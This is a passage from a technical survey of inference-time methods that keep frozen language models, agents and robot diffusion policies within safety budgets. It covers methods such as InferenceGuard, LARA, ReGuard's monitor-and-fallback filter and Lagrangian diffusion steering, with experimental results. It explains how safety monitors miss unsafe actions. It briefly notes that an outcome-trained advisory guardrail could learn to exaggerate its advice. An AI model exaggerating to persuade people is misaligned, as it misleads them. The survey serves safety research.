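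They also tried replacing the actor with a search, as BRT-Align does for language models. At each of the first five steps, the program sampled 50 actions and chose the one with the best combination of estimated CLIP reward and safety forecast. The copying score stayed near 0.47, compared with 0.21 for RADS on the same 100 prompts. However, the search was handicapped because it acted on only five of the 50 steps and counted every negative safety forecast as zero. If all 50 candidates had negative forecasts, the program picked the one with the highest CLIP estimate, regardless of safety. A better search might come closer to the trained actor, but it would still be slower.

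None of these variants tests a constraint against a fixed penalty, which would require running the same system with a well-tuned fixed λ. The "no constraint" version sets λ to zero, so its actor receives no information about safety. Its copying score of 0.500 shows that the actor needs a safety signal, but a fixed positive λ would also provide one.

The multiplier may do better than a fixed weight in this case. The margin keeps rising as the guidance norm falls, up to 0.72 at a norm of zero, where the prompt has no influence on the image. A fixed weight would therefore keep rewarding the controller for weakening the prompt even after the danger of copying had passed, whereas the multiplier falls once the average margin is positive. But a fixed penalty that applies only to negative margins could have much the same effect.

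## How can a harm budget be enforced on a frozen language model?

A language model's unfinished answer is already readable text, unlike the half-noise pictures that an image controller has to judge. A cost model (a network trained to score harm) can therefore rate the answer directly, and a controller can drop a harmful continuation before the user sees it. For this reason, many methods that put a budget on a frozen language model choose among the texts or tokens it proposes instead of changing its hidden states.

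### Choosing among candidates

The simplest method is best-of-N selection. The frozen model writes N complete answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The selection can account for harm in several ways. In the following example, the limit on cost is 1 and the model has written three answers. The last three columns show the reward minus a fixed weight times the cost.

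| Answer | Reward | Cost | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A fixed penalty selects A, B or C, depending on its weight. A filter that discards every answer above the limit and then takes the remaining answer with the highest reward selects B, whatever the scale of the rewards. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) approximates this filter by penalizing only cost above the limit, which selects B for any weight above 1.5. With ten candidates, it reports over 90% safe answers, against 60% for Safe RLHF, but its candidates come from a model its researchers had already fine-tuned for safety.

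Best-of-N uses a lot of computation on answers that go wrong in the first sentence. Reward-guided decoding instead intervenes at each token. It usually multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by exp(w × score), where the score rates the text up to and including that token, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and their scores are 0.9 and 0.4, a weight w of 2 raises the probability of the higher-scoring token to 73%. ARGS, a 2024 method, adds the weighted score to the probability of each likely token and picks the token with the highest sum.

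Scoring unfinished answers is the difficult part. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete answers, so the model may score half a sentence inaccurately. CD-Q, from 2023, trains a network to predict the reward of the finished answer from the unfinished one.

### A budget that runs down

InferenceGuard, the system of Ji and colleagues, gives each answer its own budget. It treats writing as a CMDP in which each action chooses the next token. Any token can incur a safety cost, and the completed answer incurs a task cost equal to the negative of the reward.

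The system adds one number to the state, the remaining budget z. It starts at the full budget, and after each token

z(t+1) = (z(t) − cost)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a budget of 1 and costs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, z falls to 0.7, then 0.3, then −0.2, so the third token breaks the budget. When γ is below 1, later costs count for less, and the division by γ makes the remaining budget go further. With γ = 0.8, the same three costs leave 0.875, 0.594 and 0.117, and the answer stays within the budget. The experiments used 0.999, so discounting made little difference.

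Once z reaches zero, the task cost becomes infinite, so the controller only has to minimise the task cost. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with no multiplier to adjust.

The tracker's constraint is much stricter than a limit on the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 8, the mean is 0.8, which satisfies a CMDP's budget of 1. With the tracker, each answer with a cost of 8 ends at z = −7 and counts as infinitely bad.

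A robot needs such a tracker because its position doesn't show how much harm it has caused so far. For a language model, a program could recompute z by scoring the text again. The tracker mainly helps here by giving the controller's network z directly, so the network doesn't have to infer it from hidden states.

Tracking the remaining budget, z, works properly only if costs are never negative. With a budget of 1 and costs of −2, 2.5 and 0.2, z goes from 1 to 3, then 0.5, then 0.3. The negative first cost offsets the second, so z stays above zero even though the second cost alone exceeds the original budget.

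### The almost-sure theorem

Ji and colleagues prove that if the problem with the infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite expected task cost, this policy satisfies the budget almost surely (with probability one) and has the lowest expected task cost of any policy that does. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget would have an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a finite expected cost must satisfy the budget almost surely. The penalty doesn't change the task cost within the budget, so minimising the penalised cost also solves the constrained problem.

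The theorem depends on several assumptions that the working system meets only in part.

| The theorem assumes | The working system |
|---|---|
| Safety costs are never negative | The cost model also gives negative scores |
| Some policy always stays within the budget | For some prompts, the frozen model may almost never propose a safe answer |
| The costs measure real harm correctly | A learned cost model supplies them |
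| The penalty is infinite | The penalty is a large number n |
| The controller follows the optimal policy | The controller samples a limited number of candidates and ranks them with a learned critic |

The finite penalty is the least serious of these. If a random policy has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the budget, a penalty of n = 1,000 adds only 1 to its expected cost, so n acts as a fixed penalty on violations. Ji and colleagues show that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. The system also compares individual texts rather than random policies, so every finished text within the budget ranks ahead of every text outside it as long as n is larger than the highest possible task cost.

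### The critic and the search

The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the 7-billion-parameter models it steers. It reads the frozen model's hidden states and z. One output estimates the probability that some budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost.

The frozen model generated the training data by writing five answers to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for research on harmful and helpful answers. The critic learned from the outcomes of these answers rather than from its own estimates at the next token. Because the critic's two outputs are separate, the designers can change n without retraining it. Like BRT-Align's forecasts, the critic's forecasts assume that the frozen model continues alone.

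The search then builds an answer in blocks:

1. The frozen model extends the current text to 128 candidates, each longer by 32 tokens.
2. If the critic gives a candidate more than a 50% chance of staying within the budget, the candidate's score is the predicted task cost. Otherwise its score is the penalty n. For finished answers, the program uses the actual reward and the actual remaining budget.
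3. If no candidate is acceptable, the program samples a second round. This time it forbids any token that a failed candidate had at the same position.
4. The program keeps the best quarter and repeats the process, up to 128 tokens.

If the second round also fails, the search continues with unsafe candidates and returns the best one it has at the end, so it always returns an answer.

A second version of InferenceGuard scores each unfinished text with the cost model and reward model instead of the critic. These scores show how much of the budget the text has used but not what is likely to follow, so a text with 0.01 left still counts as safe. A third version uses both the scores and the critic.

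The tracker needs a search that can look ahead or go back. Ji's group added the tracker to ARGS and to RE-Control, which edits hidden states, and found it ineffective. Both methods commit to one token at a time, so z has no effect on their choices until it reaches zero, and by then they cannot change the earlier tokens.

### How a probability of one became 91%

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which did. In the table, "penalty" means the method subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost, and "budget" means it used the tracker. The number after a search method is the number of candidates.

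| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: seconds | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.15 | 29.5% | 1.1 | 5.83 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| RE-Control, penalty | 6.19 | 29.7% | 2 | 5.91 | 75.9% | 2.6 |
| ARGS, penalty | 3.21 | 75.8% | 111 | 2.26 | 81.0% | 127 |
| Best-of-200, penalty | 5.25 | 54.2% | 58 | 6.61 | 85.8% | 58 |
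| Best-of-200, budget | 7.51 | 60.1% | 58 | 9.01 | 97.8% | 58 |
| Block search (128), penalty | 6.58 | 50.2% | 32 | 8.63 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Block search (128), budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 39 | 10.31 | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, direct costs | 7.08 | 88.1% | 65 | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 71 | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

For both best-of-N and block search, the tracker gave higher rewards than the penalty and kept more answers within the budget. The paper calls the penalised versions Lagrangian, but it used a weight of 5 for every prompt and both models, apart from one extra run with a weight of 10. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the tracker would beat a fitted multiplier.

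On Alpaca, the biggest improvement came from the second round of sampling. Block search with the tracker kept 58.9% of answers within the budget. InferenceGuard without the critic, which is essentially the same search with the second round added, kept 88.1% within it. The critic added another 2.9 percentage points. The running times fit this explanation, since the second round slowed the search on Alpaca but not on Beaver, where it was probably seldom needed. Forbidding so many tokens may also be why some of the published answers are in odd English, such as one that begins "Sorry we cannot answer questions related specifically toward causing economic panic".

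More candidates alone would not have solved the problem. With 500 complete answers per prompt, best-of-N with the tracker kept only 65.7% of Alpaca's answers within the budget, so for about a third of the prompts, none of the 500 did. The model's safe answers are evidently concentrated on some prompts and almost absent on others, because if every prompt had the same 29.5% chance of a safe answer, 100 answers would almost certainly include one.

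A limit on a running total also favors short answers, because every extra token can use up more of the budget. ARGS met the budget this way, with very short answers that were often cut off or made no sense. When it selected tokens by cost alone, 81.6% of Alpaca's answers met the budget, but the average reward was 0.19.

The theorem describes an optimal policy that the system only approximates, so the 91% safety rate doesn't contradict it, and the theorem doesn't predict how often the approximation fails. The remaining failures should be easy to detect, because the search checks finished candidates with the same cost model and budget as the evaluation. When it returns an answer over the budget, it has normally found no finished candidate within the budget. An operator could return a standard refusal in these cases. This would raise the measured safety rate to about 100%, but users would get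 a refusal for roughly 9% of the prompts.

The 100% on Beaver doesn't establish a probability of one. If the test included all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09% (at 95% confidence). Both rates also measure agreement with a cost model that had already supplied the critic's training data and guided the search, so an answer that the model wrongly scores as harmless counts as a success.

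Average costs in the experiments were as low as −4.21, so the cost model gives negative scores. Unless the tracker counts these as zero, they could increase the remaining budget. The averages also seem to measure something other than the running total, because about 70% of Alpaca's unsteered answers exceeded a total of 10, although their average cost was 1.33.

### Fitting one multiplier

InferenceGuard with a critic needs a large extra network for each frozen model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, fit a single number instead. Their method, LARA, starts from the problem

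maximise E[reward] − β × KL divergence, subject to E[cost] ≤ τ.

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the frozen model's, β sets how much this movement counts, and τ is the budget. For a given Lagrange multiplier λ, the best policy has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ frozen probability × exp((reward − λ × cost)/β).

This resembles the rule for reward-guided decoding but applies to complete answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which are equally likely under the frozen model. The harmful one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the harmless one has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0. With β = 0.25, the harmful answer has a probability of 88% at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 0.5, 12% at λ = 1 and 10% at λ = 1.05. A budget of 0.1 therefore calls for a multiplier λ of about 1.05.

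In the earlier image example, the unsafe rate jumped past the permitted 10% as λ increased. The KL term removes such jumps, because the best policy is now a mixture that changes smoothly with λ.

All that remains is to find λ. Chittepu and colleagues show that the right value minimises

g(λ) = β × E[log E[exp((reward − λ × cost)/β)]] + λτ,

where the inner average is over the frozen model's answers to a prompt and the outer one is over prompts. This is the dual function for their problem. It is convex, so it has no false minima, and a program can find the lowest point by repeatedly halving the search interval.

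In the experiments, the frozen model wrote 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models scored each answer once. Testing a new λ only requires reweighting these 40,000 answers. To be cautious, the researchers repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. This took about two minutes.

They also prove that the fitted λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the error bound is extremely loose, so practical evidence for the calibration has to come from experiments. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and λ can be at most 2, the part of the bound due to using only 20 answers per prompt is about 18,000, even though the error it bounds, in the slope of g, can never exceed 2.

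### What is exact and what is approximate

For whole answers, the formula gives the optimal policy at the fitted λ, and that policy meets the budget on average. Best-of-N only approximates this policy because it always returns the candidate with the highest reward − λ × cost, rather than sampling answers with the calculated probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues therefore advise using at least as many candidates as there were answers per prompt in calibration.

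Token-by-token decoding is a rougher approximation. Following the formula exactly would require averaging exp((reward − λ × cost)/β) over every possible continuation of every candidate token, which is far too much to compute. Methods such as ARGS and CD-Q score the unfinished text instead. The fitted λ is then a reasonable setting but has no proven connection to the budget, so the researchers call it a heuristic here.

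Their test of different budgets used best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, which they had fine-tuned on general instructions and then frozen.

| Budget τ | Fitted λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The average cost stayed below every achievable budget, usually by about 0.13, so the approximation worked well here. λ rises steeply near −4.5 because the frozen model has few answers with lower costs, and changing the weight cannot create safer candidates.

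The budget values have no obvious meaning. The main tests used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, because Llama already had a low average cost and Qwen needed a more lenient limit. An operator who wanted at most one harmful answer in 1,000 would have to work out separately which budget τ corresponds to that rate.

### How well LARA worked

Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the calibration prompts. When separate reward and cost models scored Llama's answers, best-of-20 with the fitted λ of 0.6 had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Many answers were harmful with λ = 0, while raising λ from 0.6 to 2 made answers less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model,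 did best overall.

The token-by-token methods did much worse. ARGS, CD-Q and PARGS (a variant of ARGS that trains its reward model on partial answers) were safer than the unsteered model but less helpful. CD-Q was the most harmless of the three.

GPT-4o-mini also rated the answers from 1 to 10. Its ranking of the methods was similar, but the value of λ hardly affected its ratings for best-of-20. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to give each answer something like one overall rating, and the researchers recommend the separate models for judging the trade-off.

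This is plausible, but λ may instead mainly change features that related models detect and an outside reader would not. The dataset and the judging models both come from the Peking University group behind Safe RLHF, and LARA's reward and cost models were trained on that dataset. Human ratings at several values of λ could show which explanation is right.

LARA takes far less work to set up than InferenceGuard with a critic, although both need a reward model and a cost model. But after calibration, LARA's score is a fixed penalty with the same weight λ for every prompt, and it would allow the 10% of answers with a cost of 8 if the average met the budget. If users start to send riskier prompts than the calibration set contained, the average cost can also exceed the budget until someone refits λ. InferenceGuard has a separate budget for each answer, so a change in the mix of prompts doesn't loosen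 the limit.

### Hard limits at every token

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum, c, for V, the predicted probability that the finished answer will be safe if the frozen model continues alone. The filter removes every token that would bring V below c and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

If V is exact and at least one first token passes the filter, the finished answer is safe with probability at least c. At least one token will also pass at every later step, because the current V is the average of its possible values after the next token. If that average is at least c, at least one of those values is too.

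The same averaging property limits unnecessary interventions. If the frozen model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the filter alters at most a share

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

of the answers that would have been safe anyway. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this is 11%. But c = 0.5 guarantees only that half of the answers are safe. To limit unsafe answers to 1%, c has to be 0.99, and the formula then gives 1,100%, which is no limit at all. The guarantee against needless interference is therefore useful mainly at thresholds that give weak guarantees of safety.

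In practice a network must estimate V, and both guarantees can then fail. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on unnecessary interventions by choosing c on a separate set of safe answers, but this doesn't restore the limit on harm. They also argue that a threshold is less sensitive to errors in V than the exponential rule, because an error changes the filter's decision only if V is close to c, while under the exponential rule it changes every probability. This advantage disappears if many tokens have values near the threshold.

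A program can enforce a token-level budget exactly if it can calculate the cost of each step instead of predicting it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this for copyright risk by comparing the steered model with a reference model treated as safe. The cost of a step is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any next token. This cost is never negative, and the program can always make it zero by copying the reference model's probabilities. Unused budget carries over, so with an allowance of 0.1 per token, nine steps at zero cost leave up to 1.0 for the tenth, less an initial deduction that depends on the prompt.

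If the total budget is K, no text can be more than exp(K) times as likely as it is under the reference model, or about 148 times for K = 5. Costs cannot be negative and a safe action is always available, so the method meets two of the conditions that InferenceGuard has difficulty meeting. The method suits copyright protection, since a reference model that was not trained on a protected text is very unlikely to reproduce it. It cannot prevent harm that the reference model would also cause.

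### When only the text is available

A company that uses a hosted model may have no access to its hidden states or token probabilities. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) works with a set of complete candidate responses, including a safe refusal. For each prompt, a linear program chooses the probability of returning each candidate to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average risk, measured relative to the refusal, within a budget. If the program finds no solution, the user gets the refusal.

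For answers A, B and C from the first example, with average cost limited to 1, such a program returns B about 95% of the time and A about 5%. The average reward is 6.14, compared with 6 for always returning B, but one user in 20 receives an answer with three times the permitted cost.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh present this flexibility as the method's main advantage over a threshold. They tested the method on 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 ready-made, human-labelled answers. Using the same risk scores from an external classifier, the linear program chose a safe answer for 419 instructions, compared with 338 for the best threshold. The difference came from answers that people considered safe but the classifier rated 10% to 50% likely to be unsafe.

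The method had the best result in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In most of these tests, the model rated its own candidates, which requires token probabilities that some hosted services don't provide. Llama-3.2-1B was poor at this, and on the unsafe instructions its selected answers were harmful 41.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. The method treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for harm that builds up over a conversation.

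## How do safety constraints work when the model acts in the world?

A chatbot that finds no answer within its harm budget can refuse, but an agent that acts in the world may have no safe default. In Pandya and Bland's driving simulation, the car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, so it keeps going straight if the model doesn't steer. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore always has a replacement action. They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

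### Judging actions by their outcomes

Most guardrails for agents classify text, but whether "steer left" is dangerous depends on whether something is on the left. ReGuard's margin function instead measures the state of the world. In the driving tests it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping test it is the user's budget minus the cart total.

The guardrail receives information about the world only as text, such as a description of the car's position or the contents of a web page. Its state encodes the text it has received and the agent's actions so far. From this state it estimates a safety value Q for each possible action, which is the lowest margin still to come if the agent takes that action now and the guardrail then keeps that margin as high as it can.

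Suppose the car is heading straight for the road edge, 15 metres away. According to the model's input text, the car's turning radius is 12 metres and each steering decision lasts half a second, or 5 metres of travel. If the car starts turning now, it gets no closer than 3 metres to the edge, so Q is 3. If it drives straight for one more step, it has 10 metres left and needs 12 to turn, so Q is −2.

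ReGuard is a safety filter with three parts:

- The monitor computes Q for the action that the agent proposes.
- The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q.
- The switching rule lets the agent's action through if its Q is above zero and substitutes the fallback's action otherwise.

If the agent proposes driving straight, the monitor returns −2 and the fallback turns the car. One learned function supplies all three parts of the filter. The filter has no Lagrange multiplier because it doesn't trade task reward against safety. The agent pursues the task, and the fallback takes over only when the monitor predicts a failure.

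### Training the guardrail

ReGuard is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. Its scores for the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary serve as Q-values. In the driving test, each action is a single letter, A, B or C, so an action's Q-value is the score of its letter.

Training uses double deep Q-learning. The program tries actions in the simulator, at first almost always at random, and records the margin that follows. The network then learns from the same discounted safety recursion as BRT-Align, except that here the recursion assumes the best available action is taken at the next step. The value of that action is the highest of the network's own noisy Q-value estimates, which is usually too high and can make a dangerous action look safe in a safety filter. Double Q-learning reduces this error by using one copy of the network to pick the next action and a slower-moving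 copy to supply its value.

When an action is a whole sentence, each token counts as a separate choice, but the world changes only when the sentence ends, so the discount applies only at the final token. Training on safety alone tends to turn sentences into gibberish. To avoid this, Pandya and Bland restrict each choice to the most likely tokens, those that make up 90% of the original model's probability. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, would shift the Q-values, and zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

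The driving tests also used a modified recursion, which makes the value positive only if the car can reach the end of the course without failing. The fallback can therefore drive the whole course by itself. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

### Driving

In the first test, each guardrail drove the car alone. The "privileged" guardrail learned with the same kind of algorithm but received the car's exact position and heading instead of text. The two "one-step" versions learned from a verdict on each individual action, based on the privileged guardrail's choices in one version and given by a language model acting as judge in the other. The remaining models were not trained for the task.

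In the table, F1 measures agreement with the privileged monitor about whether the car can still be saved. For the last two columns, an action counts as safe if the guardrail's own fallback kept the car safe afterwards.

| Guardrail | Reached goal | Failed | F1 | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| One-step, privileged verdicts | 81.9% | 16.2% | – | – | – |
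| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 0.99 | 99% | 56% |
| One-step, model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 0.29 | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0.29 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 0.29 | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 0.00 | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 0.78 | 52% | 58% |

(GPT-4o's 1% is probably a misprint, because a monitor that rejects every safe action should flag the unsafe ones too.)

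ReGuard nearly matched the privileged guardrail, although it had only text as input. Its F1 of 0.99 measures how well it predicts whether an ideal driver could still save the car. The last column measures how many of the actions from which its own fallback would fail are flagged, and ReGuard flags only 56% of them. It misses the other 44% because the fallback is worse than an ideal driver. For a working filter, these misses are more serious than errors in predicting what an ideal driver could do.

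The one-step method with privileged verdicts outperformed ReGuard, but it needs a teacher that knows the right action in every state. With a language model as the judge instead, the method's success rate fell to 44.4%. These results support learning from outcomes when no such teacher is available.

The comparison with the general models is weaker evidence because ReGuard trained on this course, where two obstacles always stand in the same places, while the general models saw it for the first time. GPT-5 also ran with little reasoning, and newer models may do better. The test didn't show how ReGuard would drive if someone moved the obstacles.

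### One guardrail for several agents

ReGuard needs only the agent's situation and proposed action, so Pandya and Bland could use it with Llama models of different sizes, including ones with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, without retraining it. Every agent had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with the alternatives.

One alternative was LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it rejected an action. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded agents.

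LlamaGuard paired with the one-step fallback did little better than LlamaGuard by itself, even though the fallback had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving alone. A monitor that looks one step ahead reacts to the road edge when the car is 5 metres away, but the car may need 12 metres to turn. This is good evidence for training the monitor and fallback together, so that the monitor activates the fallback early enough to help.

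### Shopping and driving advice

In the shopping test, the agent starts with up to ten items in a cart and can remove at most five before checkout. It succeeds if the final total is within $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The three Llama models without special training succeeded with four or five.

ReGuard and the best Llama models differ by only two carts out of eight. The task is also easy to solve without a learned guardrail, because a short program that repeatedly removes the most expensive item would find a solution whenever one exists. The score doesn't account for what the user wanted to buy, so it doesn't measure whether the guardrail keeps the agent useful.

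In the third setting, ReGuard gives advice instead of steering directly. It writes a short sentence to a driver simulated by Llama-3.1-8B, which then chooses how to steer. A "stubborn" version of the driver follows only advice that sounds urgent and otherwise picks a different option. ReGuard advises either at every step or only when its monitor flags the driver's intended action.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached goal | Failed | F1 against privileged driver |
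|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when the monitor objects | 64.2% | 25.4% | 0.84 |
| Ordinary | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B, every step | 82.4% | 16.6% | 0.97 |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, every step | 84.9% | 15.1% | 0.99 |
| Stubborn | None | 26.4% | 67.8% | 0.47 |
| Stubborn | ReGuard, when the monitor objects | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.65 |
| Stubborn | Untrained Llama-3.2-1B, every step | 42.9% | 56.7% | 0.66 |
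| Stubborn | ReGuard, every step | 53.3% | 46.5% | 0.76 |

Both advisers received the correct steering action from the privileged guardrail in their prompts, so the test mainly measures whether they could persuade the driver. This explains why the untrained model did nearly as well as ReGuard with the ordinary driver. Training helped more with the stubborn driver, with whom ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals. But the margin depends only on where the car ends up, not on whether the advice is honest, so a guardrail trained this way could also learn to exaggerate.

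Failures were more common when the monitor determined when to give advice, even though it gave advice at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver. It probably gave no advice at some steps where advice was needed, which fits the low rate at which it flagged unsafe actions in the first test.

All three settings are simulations with accurate text descriptions and a margin that a program can calculate exactly. Real sensor readings contain errors, real drivers are less predictable than a prompted model, and many harms, such as a leak of private data, have no obvious distance to measure. Training also requires the agent to fail many times, so it needs a simulator that reproduces those failures accurately. Pandya and Bland acknowledge that such simulators are still lacking for many agents. They add that the learned filter has no formal guarantee and that each guardrail covers only the safety rule it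 was trained on.

### Steering a robot through its noise

ReGuard replaces an action after the agent has proposed it. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which are diffusion models trained on human demonstrations to generate the robot's next movements. With these policies, a controller can intervene before an action is proposed, by choosing the initial noise.

In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) introduce DSRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a small controller that chooses the noise fed to a frozen policy. The more efficient version has two critics. The first learns from experience how much reward each movement brings. The second learns from random noise samples to predict the score that the first critic gives to the movement the frozen policy produces from each sample. The second critic can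 therefore rate noise that the robot has never tried, and in one comparison this halved the experience needed.

DSRL learns fast enough to use on real robots. When a robot arm had to put a cube in a bowl, the frozen policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and the steered policy succeeded in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice attempts. With π₀, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, DSRL raised the success rate at switching on a toaster from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20.

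In DSRL, the robots received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A robot that knocks over a glass while completing the task gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so DSRL contains no safety constraint.

### A limit on unfamiliar noise

LP-DS adds a constraint to this design. Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, start from ordinary random noise and let the controller add a shift to it. The controller maximises expected reward subject to

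average squared length of the shift ≤ δ,

with δ = 0.35 in most experiments, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training. In form this is a CMDP constraint on a frozen generator, with the size of the shift as the cost and δ as the budget.

The purpose is to keep the noise within the range used to train the frozen policy. Wagenmaker's group argue that a diffusion policy produces only familiar actions whatever noise it receives. Simsir and Oguz dispute this, and show DSRL's noise growing on a simulated running robot while performance declines. However, their demonstration allowed noise vectors up to a length of 100. Random noise has a typical length equal to the square root of the number of values in it, so 100 would be normal for 10,000 values, far more than this robot's movements contain. A tighter cap would have prevented much of the drift. Staying close to ordinary random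 noise also matters because the noise critic in both methods is trained only on such noise and may be badly wrong about anything else.

On most of the simulated tasks, LP-DS did better than DSRL and three methods that retrain the policy. On a walking task, its return was about 5,000, compared with about 4,000 for the best alternative. Simsir and Oguz also trained controllers in simulation and used them on a real robot arm. The arm successfully placed a cube in 33 of 40 trials, up from 18 with the frozen policy alone, and hung a mug by its handle in 17 of 20, up from 11. The improvement on the cube task is clear, but a gap as large as the one on the mug task would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Simsir and Oguz did not test DSRL on the arm or count collisions or damage.

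Removing the Lagrangian term on a task with a simulated hand reduced success and made the movements less varied. The experiment did not include a fixed penalty on the shift, so it shows that some limit helps, but not that the multiplier is better than a well-chosen weight.

Limiting how far a robot departs from familiar behaviour does not necessarily limit harm. Suppose someone puts a vase in the path that the robot learned from its demonstrations. A shift of zero satisfies the LP-DS constraint, but the robot hits the vase every time. Going round the vase may take a large shift, which the constraint discourages.

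Simsir and Oguz tested a simple navigation task with four equally good goals. With a budget of 0.01, the controller still visited several goals, while with a budget of 0.1 it settled on one, which they count as a loss of diversity. But if one of the goals became dangerous, a safe controller would have to stop going there, and a tight budget would make that harder.

The constraint can still prevent one kind of harm, the erratic movements that a policy may produce from strange noise. Simsir and Oguz claim only that it partly reduces risk, and they recommend separate safety checks. The limit applies to an average, so it allows occasional large shifts.

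### Constraints without a trained controller

Constrained Diffusers does the reverse of LP-DS, limiting harm explicitly without training a controller. The method, from Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, works with diffusion models that generate a whole path at once. The user writes the constraint as a formula, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and the program enforces it during denoising in one of three ways:

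- Projection takes the usual denoising step and then moves to the nearest path that satisfies the constraint.
- The primal-dual method adds a push away from violations to each step, with a Lagrange multiplier as its strength.
- The augmented Lagrangian method also includes the squared penalty on violations.

As in SaP, the multiplier adapts at inference, here over the denoising steps of a single plan.

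When a robot carries out its plan, the constraint also limits how quickly the margin may shrink. If the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, a margin of 1 metre can fall to 0.8 metres and then 0.64, but it never reaches zero. Control engineers call this rule a discrete control barrier function. A separate trained network then computes the action that takes the robot from one planned state to the next.

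Zhang and Papachristodoulou's group tested the methods in a maze with added obstacles, on two simulated robots with limits on joint speed, and on a ball that had to avoid a moving obstacle. The table shows total violation, except in the last column, which shows the violation rate.

| Method | Maze, planned | Hopper, planned | Hopper, carried out | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, carried out | Ball, carried out |
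|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 7.32 | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 37.7% |
| Projection | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 | 25.8% |
| Primal-dual | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 2.2% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.6% |

Projection produced plans with no violations, but the robots still broke the limit when they carried them out. On the swimmer and the ball, the two Lagrangian methods were much safer in practice, even though their swimmer plans had some violations. Constraining a plan therefore makes the robot safer only to the extent that the robot can follow it. On the hopper, the differences in execution are too small to rank the three methods.

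Projection was also slow when it had to solve an optimisation problem at each step. It took 0.93 seconds per denoising step on the hopper, compared with about 0.003 for the Lagrangian methods.

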